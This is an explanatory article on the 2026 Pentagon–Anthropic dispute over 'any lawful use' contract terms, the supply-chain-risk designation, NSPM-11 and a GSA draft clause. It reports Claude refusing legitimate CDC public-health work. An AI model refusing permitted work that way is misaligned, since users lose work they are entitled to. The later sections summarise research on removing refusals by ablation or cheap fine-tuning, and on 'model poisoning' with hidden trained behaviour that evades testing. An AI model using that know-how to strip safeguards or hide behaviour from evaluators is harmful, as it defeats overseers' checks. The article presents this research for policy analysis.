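# Government pressure on AI developers to lift safety restrictions for national-security use

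## What the dispute between AI developers and the Pentagon is about

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) wants to use the AI models it buys for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to most such uses but refuses to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human. The disagreement became public in early 2026. Within weeks the government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude and declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national-security systems. The two sides were still in court in late November 2026. The lawsuits refer to the department as the Department of War, the name it has used for itself since September 2025.

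Pentagon officials argue that a supplier that restricts certain uses of its product gains a veto over military operations. Anthropic responds that it leaves operations to the military and only states in advance which kinds of work its product is unfit for or which it will not support. The Pentagon was also pressing OpenAI, Google and xAI for the same terms, according to Axios' February 2026 article *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*.

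### What a language model does for a military customer

Claude is a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from enormous collections of text and produces answers, analyses or computer code on request. With access to tools such as a database or a command line, it can carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. An intelligence analyst might use it to find every mention of one shipping company in thousands of reports. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists its military uses as intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. None of these uses requires the model to fire a weapon, though its output may inform a human who does.

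Such models also make mistakes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that they can depart from what their developers intended or repeat errors in their training data, and that the danger grows when they act with little supervision. The order is the best single account of the dispute because the judge, Rita Lin, set out the facts that the parties did not contest. In several places, however, "undisputed" means that Anthropic filed sworn statements and the government offered no evidence against them.

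Much of the military's work takes place on classified networks, which are closed to the public internet, so a company cannot serve them through its website. Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors, such as Palantir, whose software combines and analyses data for the armed forces. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test the model, and once they approve it, it runs on machines that Anthropic does not control. According to Anthropic's unrebutted evidence, the company cannot read what military users type, alter the model or switch it off.

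A usage policy is the part of a developer's contract that lists what customers may not do with its model. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work was already looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but had always excluded the two uses now in dispute. The District Court for the Northern District of California described the policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. Developers can also train a model to decline certain requests regardless of the contract, and courts later disagreed about how far the two kinds of limit can be separated.

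### From Project Maven to looser rules

Google faced an earlier version of this conflict in 2018, when the pressure came from its own staff. Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that applied machine learning to images from drones and other reconnaissance aircraft. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that Google's software classified objects in the footage as cars, buildings or people. Such labels can help a human operator find and verify a target for a drone strike. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest to the chief executive. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles, promising not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The programme continued without Google. Palantir built what became the Maven Smart System, which later included Claude.

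In January 2024, OpenAI deleted the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a prohibition on developing weapons. Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. A year later, according to Axios, both companies and xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for unclassified work without the guardrails that apply to ordinary users.

By the time Anthropic's dispute began, the large American developers had mostly stopped refusing military work as such. Anthropic had never been the most reluctant of them. Claude was the first model the Pentagon brought into its classified networks, and a senior administration official conceded to Axios that replacing it quickly would be difficult because competitors were behind in specialised government applications.

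### From cooperation to ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had access through Anthropic's partners to Claude Gov, a set of models made for national-security customers. The government's confidence in Anthropic seems to have grown. After 18 months of vetting, a Pentagon agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August the government's central purchasing agency arranged to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The two restrictions were in force throughout, and the District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had not treated them as a sign of any security risk.

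The Pentagon changed its terms in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, its new generative AI platform. It demanded that Anthropic remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dated this demand to September in its later petition for a rehearing, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The company gave up most of the restrictions but kept two.

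From 4 December Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. The exchange stayed respectful. Amodei wrote on 15 January that his proposals were based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

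Michael later declared that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that they expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the restrictions. His memorandum of March 2026 described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy itself, and she described the remark as an offer to permit exceptions. The two readings overlap, because a supplier that is willing to waive a rule on request has softened it but still requires an officer to ask for permission during an operation.

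Meanwhile, both sides publicly hardened their positions. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" term in the department's AI contracts. That month, Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons within democracies.

### The raid in Venezuela

In January 2026 US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Axios reported that the military used Claude in the operation through Palantir. A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive later asked a Palantir executive whether Claude was used in the raid, in a way that implied disapproval because people had been shot. Anthropic denied this. Its spokesperson said the company had not discussed particular operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners outside routine technical conversations.

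Michael gave a similar account in a declaration of 17 March, without naming the executive. The District Court for the Northern District of California could not tell from the record whether the supposed question concerned Claude's ability to do the work, the legality or morality of the operation, or something else. Michael identified no step that Anthropic had taken to stop the use. Before the government imposed any sanction, Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and the government does not dispute this.

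Michael's own memorandum described the use as clearly permitted under the existing terms of service, so on the Pentagon's account the raid breached neither restriction. The remaining dispute is over a conversation whose wording nobody has published. Officials took that conversation as a warning that they might not be able to count on Claude in the next operation. The federal appeals court in Washington gave weight to that worry, citing a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation as a source of the department's uncertainty, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

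### The last week of February

On Tuesday 24 February Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth. According to Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or insecure. The meeting ended with an ultimatum that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies unless it accepted "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on Friday. Hegseth also raised the alternative of obtaining Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to prioritise national-defence orders.

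Anthropic refused on Thursday. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for refusing the two uses. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's models are not reliable enough and proper oversight does not exist yet, though he wrote that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence one day. He also wrote that he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, and that it had not accepted. He objected to mass domestic surveillance in principle. The government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he argued that AI can assemble such scattered data into a picture of anyone's life. Better engineering might one day remove his objection to autonomous weapons, but it would make his objection to surveillance more pressing.

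President Donald Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on Friday 27 February, he posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though departments such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with it. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

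### The formal notices and the lawsuits

Michael's four-page memorandum, the only statement of the government's reasons in the California record, is dated 2 March, after the announcements. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and notices went out the next day under two laws. One was Section 3252, the Pentagon's own supply chain statute. The other was Section 4713, which is part of a 2018 procurement law and defines the risk more broadly, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

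Negotiations continued. On the morning of 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memorandum, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" and attached new contract language. Judge Lin found the two documents difficult to reconcile. On the same day, the press published an internal message in which Amodei had harshly attacked the Pentagon and OpenAI. In his statement of 5 March, *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the message's tone and argued that the letter applied only to Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, a far narrower restriction than Hegseth had announced on X. The Pentagon's chief information officer meanwhile gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

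On 9 March Anthropic sued in San Francisco over the Section 3252 designation and the wider bans, and in Washington over the Section 4713 designation. On 27 August Judge Lin struck down the Section 3252 designation and the wider bans, and held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one (Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

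## How a developer's restrictions are built into a military AI system

Anthropic restricts the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs separate software that monitors for harmful use, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described these as three layers of protection and noted that Claude Gov has only some of them. Once Claude Gov runs on a classified network, Anthropic cannot operate any of the layers itself, but it still has a contract and can shape the next version of the model.

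### Training

A language model consists of billions of numbers, known as weights, that determine how it responds to input. After the model has learned to predict text, the developer trains it further to make some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this with an earlier Claude. An automated process rewarded or penalised the model's answers according to whether they fitted a short list of written principles. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer "constitution" of 79 pages. It gives reasons for the behaviour the company wants, in the hope that a model that has learned those reasons will apply them to cases the document does not cover.

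A refusal that comes from training is a tendency of the whole model, so an administrator cannot delete it like an entry in a list of rules. It operates wherever the model runs, whether or not the developer can see how the model is being used. It is also imprecise, so a model may refuse a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, or carry out a harmful task that a user has split into innocent-looking steps.

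Anthropic trained Claude Gov differently from the commercial model. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington case, explains that standard versions of Claude may refuse to work with classified material and that the company trained Claude Gov to handle such material better. Claude's published constitution may not apply to Claude Gov. It covers "mainline, general-access" models, and Anthropic told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution".

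Abiri concludes that the constitution does not govern the military versions. Anthropic's wording is weaker and would also fit a military model governed by most of the document. The difference matters for surveillance because the constitution instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks, and a government compiling files on its opponents would be an obvious case. An outsider cannot predict from the published constitution alone whether Claude Gov would refuse such a request.

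### Real-time safeguards

The second layer consists of programs that run alongside the model, such as classifiers that score what a user types or what the model writes for signs of harm. On the commercial version of Claude, such programs detect in real time activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and can intervene in some cases. Because they are separate from the model, an engineer can adjust them or switch them off without changing its weights.

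Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything or affect the model's behaviour, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and it said in its brief that it can neither operate nor access any monitoring system on the deployed model. The scores could help a government inspector find suspicious requests afterwards, but they give Anthropic no way to enforce its policy.

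### The usage policy

The usage policy is written for people, who apply it when an official or contractor decides whether a task is allowed and again if the parties later argue about a breach. Anthropic says the policy is meant to exclude "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", and that it has never supplied a model to any customer without such a policy. It added a government-specific addendum for the Pentagon, and the companies whose platforms carry Claude Gov had to accept the addendum.

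The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare are contract terms. Judge Lin's description of Claude Gov mentions no training aimed specifically at either use, so the contract is the only known barrier specific to them.

The two sides fought hard over a sentence that the developer could not enforce. A contract can still constrain a large organisation, because its lawyers and procurement officers read the terms and tell others to follow them. The Pentagon could have kept the restrictions and quietly disregarded them, so its insistence on deleting them suggests that it expected to be bound by them.

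### One request in three settings

Suppose an analyst has bought a year of phone-location records for a city. The analyst gives the records to Claude and asks it to compile a profile of every resident, showing where each person sleeps, works and worships and whom they meet.

The commercial version of the model might decline the request because it looks like surveillance. If the analyst conceals the purpose and asks only for the address where each phone is overnight, the model may well comply. The real-time safeguards might still catch the activity, perhaps from the pattern of many such requests. If both fail, the analyst has still broken the usage policy.

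With Claude Gov and the restriction in place, whether the model answers again depends on its training. If it does, the monitor attaches a risk score to the prompt, and the analyst receives the profiles. Anthropic sees neither the prompt nor the score. If the task counts as mass surveillance of Americans, somebody has broken the contract, but Anthropic would learn of it only through a leak or if the government disclosed it. Only a supervisor or lawyer who knew the contract and forbade the task could have prevented the work.

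If the restriction is removed from the contract, the model still produces the same profiles from the same records, but the supervisor has to ask only whether the law permits the task. It may, since agencies can lawfully buy much of this data. The new contract does not change the model's training, however. If that training leads Claude Gov to decline the request, the analyst will have to use another model or wait for Anthropic to supply one that complies.

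### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

The best-documented case of Claude refusing government work involved a public health agency and had nothing to do with weapons or surveillance. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the general commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. Judge Lin did not record what the prompts were. The model may have refused because the CDC has to ask about dangerous pathogens to study epidemics, and such questions can look like those of someone planning an attack.

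Anthropic worked with outside partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. In emails to the Pentagon during the contract talks, the company called the problem "almost resolved" and attributed it to the commercial model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or even negligence, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

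Government lawyers nonetheless cited the incident repeatedly. The appeals court in Washington also gave weight to refusals. According to MeriTalk, it pointed to restrictions Anthropic had encoded into Claude that had prevented the model from doing tasks for government users. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

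The incident is weak evidence about Claude Gov, because the CDC was not using it. No one at Anthropic decided to stop the agency's work, but the incident does show that safeguards designed for the general public can unintentionally obstruct a legitimate government user, who may then need the developer's help to fix the problem. The Pentagon's complaint is more serious when a military unit meets an unexpected refusal during an operation, because the unit may not be able to wait for that help as a health agency usually can.

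### Back doors, updates and testing

The Pentagon at first warned of much more than refusals. In his memorandum of 2 March, Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of back doors, which are hidden ways into a system that bypass its normal controls, and of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. On 17 March he declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

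Anthropic answered with a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. He stated that a deployed model is static, so it does not learn from its users or degrade over time. Anthropic has no remote kill switch and cannot patch a running model the way software companies patch ordinary programs. To change Claude's behaviour, it has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one.

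This account comes from an interested party, but the government did not contradict it in California. Judge Lin found nothing in the government's record that described, even in outline, how a back door would work. A week after his first declaration, Michael submitted a second that omitted the shutdown and discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". In the Washington case, they also dropped the claim that the developer keeps control after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

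In Washington, Michael argued in a further declaration that Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery, citing its engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that these engineers can access a deployed model only with the Pentagon's permission, and that they then work under its instructions and oversight. Some Anthropic employees may therefore have access to a running system in practice, but the Pentagon controls whether they do, which makes this an ordinary problem of supervising contractors.

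By the summer, the government's case rested on what it called "model poisoning". It argued that Anthropic could secretly train a future version of its model to behave badly in certain situations. Lawfare, covering the July hearing, described the fear that undisclosed guardrails would enforce the company's private morality and endanger soldiers and civilians.

Hidden behavior trained into a model is a more plausible concern than a kill switch. The developer chooses the training, and nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code, so a buyer has to infer how the model will behave from samples of its answers. If a developer trained a model to give poor advice only when a prompt described one kind of operation, any test that left out such prompts would miss the fault.

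However, as a defence, the Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of humans. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests and only responds to feedback. If a new version fails, the Pentagon can keep the old one. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed that the government's record contained no explanation of why such testing would miss drift or hidden biases.

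Two government statements also weaken the poisoning theory as a complaint about Anthropic in particular. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so any supplier could do what it feared from Anthropic. Its lawyers also wrote that the risk existed whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. If so, Anthropic could not have removed the risk by signing the "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic similarly argues that a company bent on sabotage would have accepted the Pentagon's wording and stayed in the supply chain.

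National Law Review reports that the appeals court in Washington nevertheless considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory issue updates, and that it treated restrictions embedded through training as a way of "manipulating" the product. Anthropic can undoubtedly build such restrictions into future versions. But the word "updates" can mislead, because an update to Claude Gov is a new product that the customer tests before installing.

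*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes how a supplier can influence military decisions without secret access or bad intent. The supplier can build refusals into the model, change the model's behaviour between versions, or withdraw the service. The customer may also be unable to find out why the model suppressed an answer. Claude Gov's arrangements reduce the risk from changes between versions, since the Pentagon decides when to install a new one, but they do little about built-in refusals. Anthropic cannot remove a delivered model from a classified network, but it can decline to supply the next one, which would leave an army that has built its routines around Claude with an ageing product.

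As a remedy, Wei and Shu propose that the state own the software around the model. That software would send each task to one of several interchangeable models, apply the state's own rules, keep logs and require human approval before action. The state would also have the right to stay on a version it trusts ("pinning") and to return to an earlier one ("rollback"). Their paper is conceptual and reports no trial of the design. If Claude refused a task, the system could pass it to a rival's model, but it could not make Claude perform the task, and it would be little help if every capable model refused.

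### What removing a restriction involves

The parties can remove a contractual restriction by deleting a sentence from the contract. The change takes effect when they sign, requires no engineering and does not alter the model's answers. The Pentagon sought this kind of change when it demanded an end to Anthropic's usage restrictions.

An engineer would loosen or remove real-time safeguards by raising the score at which a classifier blocks a request, exempting a particular customer or switching the classifier off. Claude Gov has no such block to remove, because its monitor never blocks anything.

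Refusals that come from training take the most work to remove. The developer has to assemble examples of requests the model should now accept, train a new version on them and check what else has changed. The cloud providers and the Pentagon then repeat their own tests before the new version replaces the old. A customer that wants a model to do everything the law allows may therefore need the developer to retrain it as well as give permission. A developer that agreed to delete a contract clause could still object to retraining the model.

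### Whether retraining changes other behaviour

Experiments on other models suggest that refusals are easy to remove and that the side effects depend on the method. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reports that 13 openly available chat models each had a single pattern of internal activity that accompanied refusals. When the researchers suppressed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests and kept most of their abilities, although they did worse on a test of truthful answering. The method requires access to a model's weights but not full retraining, and it removes refusals in general rather than for one chosen task.

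Further training can likewise weaken restrictions that a developer meant to keep. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with many kinds of harmful requests after it was trained on only ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the model's refusals, though less severely. A developer that retrained a model to help with one kind of military task would need to check that it had not also become more likely to help with, say, biological weapons.

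Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws without telling them. About a fifth of the model's answers to a selected set of unrelated questions were then hostile or harmful. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. Models trained simply to comply with harmful requests also gave far fewer hostile answers. The context of a training example seems to matter at least as much as the behavior it shows.

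In 2023, Anthropic invited about a thousand Americans to propose principles for an AI constitution, trained a model on their principles and compared it with one trained on the company's own list. Abiri reports that the two lists overlapped by roughly half. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language and reasoning. A developer can evidently change the values it trains for without making the model less capable, but this experiment did not involve removing a refusal.

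Given these findings, retraining Claude Gov to accept a restricted use is unlikely to damage its general abilities. But the findings are also a reason to test the retrained model far beyond that use, since it might refuse less elsewhere or, if the training examples looked like wrongdoing, behave worse in ways nobody had asked for. None of these experiments involved trying to remove one refusal from a model like Claude Gov while keeping all the others.

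## What an "any lawful use" clause requires

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon was asking Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 it made the same demand a rule for every AI supplier in a six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). Most of the document is about speed. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of public release, and he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a model does not behave as people intend.

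The clause comes near the end, in a paragraph on "responsible AI". Hegseth wrote that the department must use models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into any department contract for AI services. In the same paragraph, he banned models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and ordered tests of objectivity within 90 days.

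A model's trained refusal to compile files on a city's residents does not clearly fall under the ban on usage policies or the ban on ideological tuning. The first ban concerns the contract, and the refusal is not a contract term. The second concerns how a developer trains its model, but people will disagree about whether the refusal is ideological.

### What the memorandum replaced

The clause's most obvious effect was to set aside the supplier's usage policy. Hegseth also narrowed what the department means by responsible AI. In a speech on 12 January, quoted by LexBlog, he defined it as truthful AI that the department employs securely and within the laws governing its activities.

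Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that the strategy does not mention ethical use, including the department's own AI ethics principles. It concludes that AI uses would now have to meet only the legal standard for military force in general, with no higher standard for autonomous systems. Yet Hegseth did not expressly withdraw the department's long-stated preference for meaningful human control. Defense One expects confusion because commanders may interpret that preference differently or ignore it.

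### How the clause works

An "any lawful use" clause requires the seller to give up its list of banned uses. Officials have to check the law in force at the time, rather than the contract, to see whether a task is allowed.

In the earlier example of the analyst who profiles a city from purchased phone-location records, a lawyer would ask whether the analyst's agency has the authority to hold and analyse the records, and whether a statute or a constitutional right forbids it. Agencies need a legal basis for what they do, so the lack of a ban is not quite enough, though many grants of authority are broad. If the lawyer approves the project, the analyst can go ahead without asking the developer. An inspector or a congressional committee may review the decision later. A court will review it only if somebody sues, which people rarely do when they don't know about the analysis.

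An "any lawful use" clause does not permit unlawful uses, so a developer could argue that an agency had broken the contract by breaking the law. But the developer would first have to learn what the agency had done and then prove that it was illegal, probably against the government's own legal opinion that it was lawful. Under Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans, the company would still have to discover the use, but it could win without showing that the agency had broken any law.

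The permitted uses also change without negotiation, because a company that signs accepts future law as well as present law. If Congress prohibited agencies from buying location records, the analyst's project would fall outside the contract on the day the law took effect. If government lawyers interpreted an existing statute more permissively, a forbidden project could become permitted just as quickly, and the developer might not find out.

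Amodei's main worry about autonomous weapons was whether models are good enough for the task, and a use can be legal even if the model does it poorly. The law of war requires care in choosing targets, so using a sufficiently unreliable system could be illegal. But under the clause, the military decides whether a system is reliable enough to be lawful, and the developer's opinion has no contractual force.

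### Which rules count as law

The Constitution, acts of Congress and the treaties that bind the United States in war plainly count as law under the clause. Rules that the executive branch writes for itself, such as Pentagon directives, are harder to classify. Officers must follow these directives, but the defense secretary can rewrite them without asking Congress.

LexBlog understands the department to want no usage constraints "beyond those imposed by statute". On that reading, a use could violate a directive and still count as lawful under the contract. The January memorandum also made internal rules easier to set aside. Hegseth told Michael to establish a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. This particularly affects autonomous weapons, because the main American policy on them is a Pentagon directive.

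A clause that refers only to "lawful" use doesn't specify which directives count or whether later changes to them apply. The parties could avoid some of this uncertainty by specifying both.

### Fixed bans and copies of current law

Anthropic's two restrictions apply regardless of what the law allows, so its ban on mass surveillance of Americans would hold even if Congress expressly authorised such surveillance. This makes the restrictions predictable for the developer, but the customer may have to ask for an exception in an emergency that nobody foresaw. Fixed bans need interpretation too, since Anthropic and the Pentagon could disagree over whether profiling one city amounts to "mass" surveillance. They also do not cover dangerous uses that their drafters overlooked.

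Negotiators can also copy existing legal limits into the contract. At first this adds no new prohibitions, though it gives the developer a clearer contractual claim if the customer breaks the rule. If the government later loosens the law, the old limit still applies for as long as the contract does, provided the contract reproduces the old rule or refers to the statute as it stood on a certain date. If the contract instead refers to the statute "as amended", the limit changes with the law, and the result is close to an "any lawful use" clause.

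When the law becomes stricter, an agency must follow it under all three kinds of contract, because a private agreement cannot authorise an agency to break a statute. The contracts differ in effect when the law becomes more permissive or, as Amodei argued about surveillance, has not been updated to address what AI can do.

### How the government normally buys software

Government software contracts commonly include restrictions written by the seller. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, starts from the seller's standard licence and uses standard clauses in its commercial contracts to override terms that federal law does not permit. One of these clauses prevents violations of the Anti-Deficiency Act, which forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided. A promise to cover all of a software company's future legal losses, for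 example, would violate the Act.

The remaining licence terms stay in force, but an order of precedence determines which document prevails when two conflict. A GSA (2018) rule on licence agreements placed these terms among the addenda to the contract. They rank below the schedule of supplies and services, which sets out what the government is buying.

By this standard a usage policy is an ordinary licence term, since a company's refusal to support autonomous weapons does not normally conflict with federal law. The Pentagon buys under its own supplement to the federal purchasing rules, and any buyer may ask for better terms or choose another supplier. A seller's restrictions used to apply by default unless they conflicted with the law. Hegseth changed that default, and under the clause the government may use the product for any purpose the law does not forbid.

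The law firm Holland & Knight warned in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) of tension between such a clause and the safety guardrails and acceptable-use policies common in commercial AI. It suggested that contractors might need separate products for the Pentagon. Anthropic already had such a product, Claude Gov, but its dispute with the Pentagon shows that a separate product does not resolve the tension if the developer wants to keep some of its commercial restrictions in it.

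### NSPM-11 and control over the system

President Trump extended the policy beyond the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum applies to the military, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national-security role, and replaces one that President Biden signed in October 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

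Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 does not contain the words "any lawful use". It focuses on who can control a system once the government depends on it. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of such a system, disable it or degrade it. They must also ensure that no company can make material changes without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording leaves unclear whether approval would also allow a company to keep the power to disable the system. The more natural reading is that approval matters only for changes, so a company could update a model with consent but could not keep the power to disable it.

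The test is what a company can do, whatever it intends. A developer that runs a model on its own servers would struggle to pass, because it can close the customer's account. Claude Gov should do better if Anthropic's description of it is right. Its usage policy does not physically prevent anything.

Refusals that come from training are harder to classify. They can prevent a use, but the developer builds them in before the government tests and accepts the model. NSPM-11 also requires systems to be "steerable", which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives. An agency could cite that requirement to ask for retraining, although Trump did not specify who must be able to shape the behaviour.

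### Ending contracts and granting waivers

NSPM-11 also directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Agencies may do so for default, when the contractor has failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, when the government no longer wants the contract. The order also covers subcontractors, which matters for a developer like Anthropic, whose model reached the Pentagon through Palantir and other partners.

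According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), NSPM-11 targets AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Trump's wording is narrower, because a company would have to act against the policies repeatedly, and those policies do not expressly prohibit usage restrictions. A developer could argue that a contractual limit it cannot enforce technically leaves the government in full control. The government could reply that a supplier that keeps insisting on limits is trying to prevent use. NSPM-11 does not settle the point, and the agency that wants the contract ended makes the first decision.

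Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to one year where national security requires the relationship to continue. The permitted grounds include operational needs, testing and sharing threat intelligence. The agency head must report each exception in writing to the president's science and national-security advisers within 30 days. Trump did not say whether agencies can renew an exception. An agency may need one because it depends on the company it is supposed to drop. To reduce that dependence, Trump gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so they can quickly bring in advanced models from several suppliers.

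### The surveillance provision

NSPM-11 forbids national-security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance. The ban adds little to existing law, which already prohibited unlawful surveillance. If an agency has authority to buy and analyse location records, the ban does not stop it from profiling a whole city.

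In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The final provisions of NSPM-11 support at least part of that criticism, since the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Someone an agency had unlawfully watched would have to rely on the Constitution or a statute.

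Some of the policy is also secret. Trump ordered a classified annex within 90 days, along with an update of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive and a new policy on AI in national-security systems. A developer whose staff lack clearances may therefore be unable to read some of the rules that shape the government's demands.

### The clause for civilian agencies

GSA came close to imposing a stronger version of the Pentagon's demand on civilian purchases. On 6 March 2026, shortly after the government's break with Anthropic, it released a draft titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft would have required a seller to grant an irrevocable licence to use its AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the duration of the contract. It also said the system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or conduct analyses because of the seller's discretionary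 policies.

The second requirement went beyond permission to cover what the product would do. But GSA added that sellers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. A seller might have had to switch off a classifier that blocked a lawful request, but could have left in place a refusal the model learned in training. The draft did not explain how a model with such a refusal would satisfy the rule against refusing.

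GSA gave the clause priority over the seller's terms by treating it as part of the schedule of supplies and services, which ranks above the licence. It also made the direct contractor answerable for the companies behind the product. Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would have to vouch for its AI provider's compliance, even though it uses the provider's model under a standard online agreement it cannot negotiate. However, the agency and the seller could agree to revise the licence paragraph for an individual order, so an agency could have accepted restrictions like Anthropic's.

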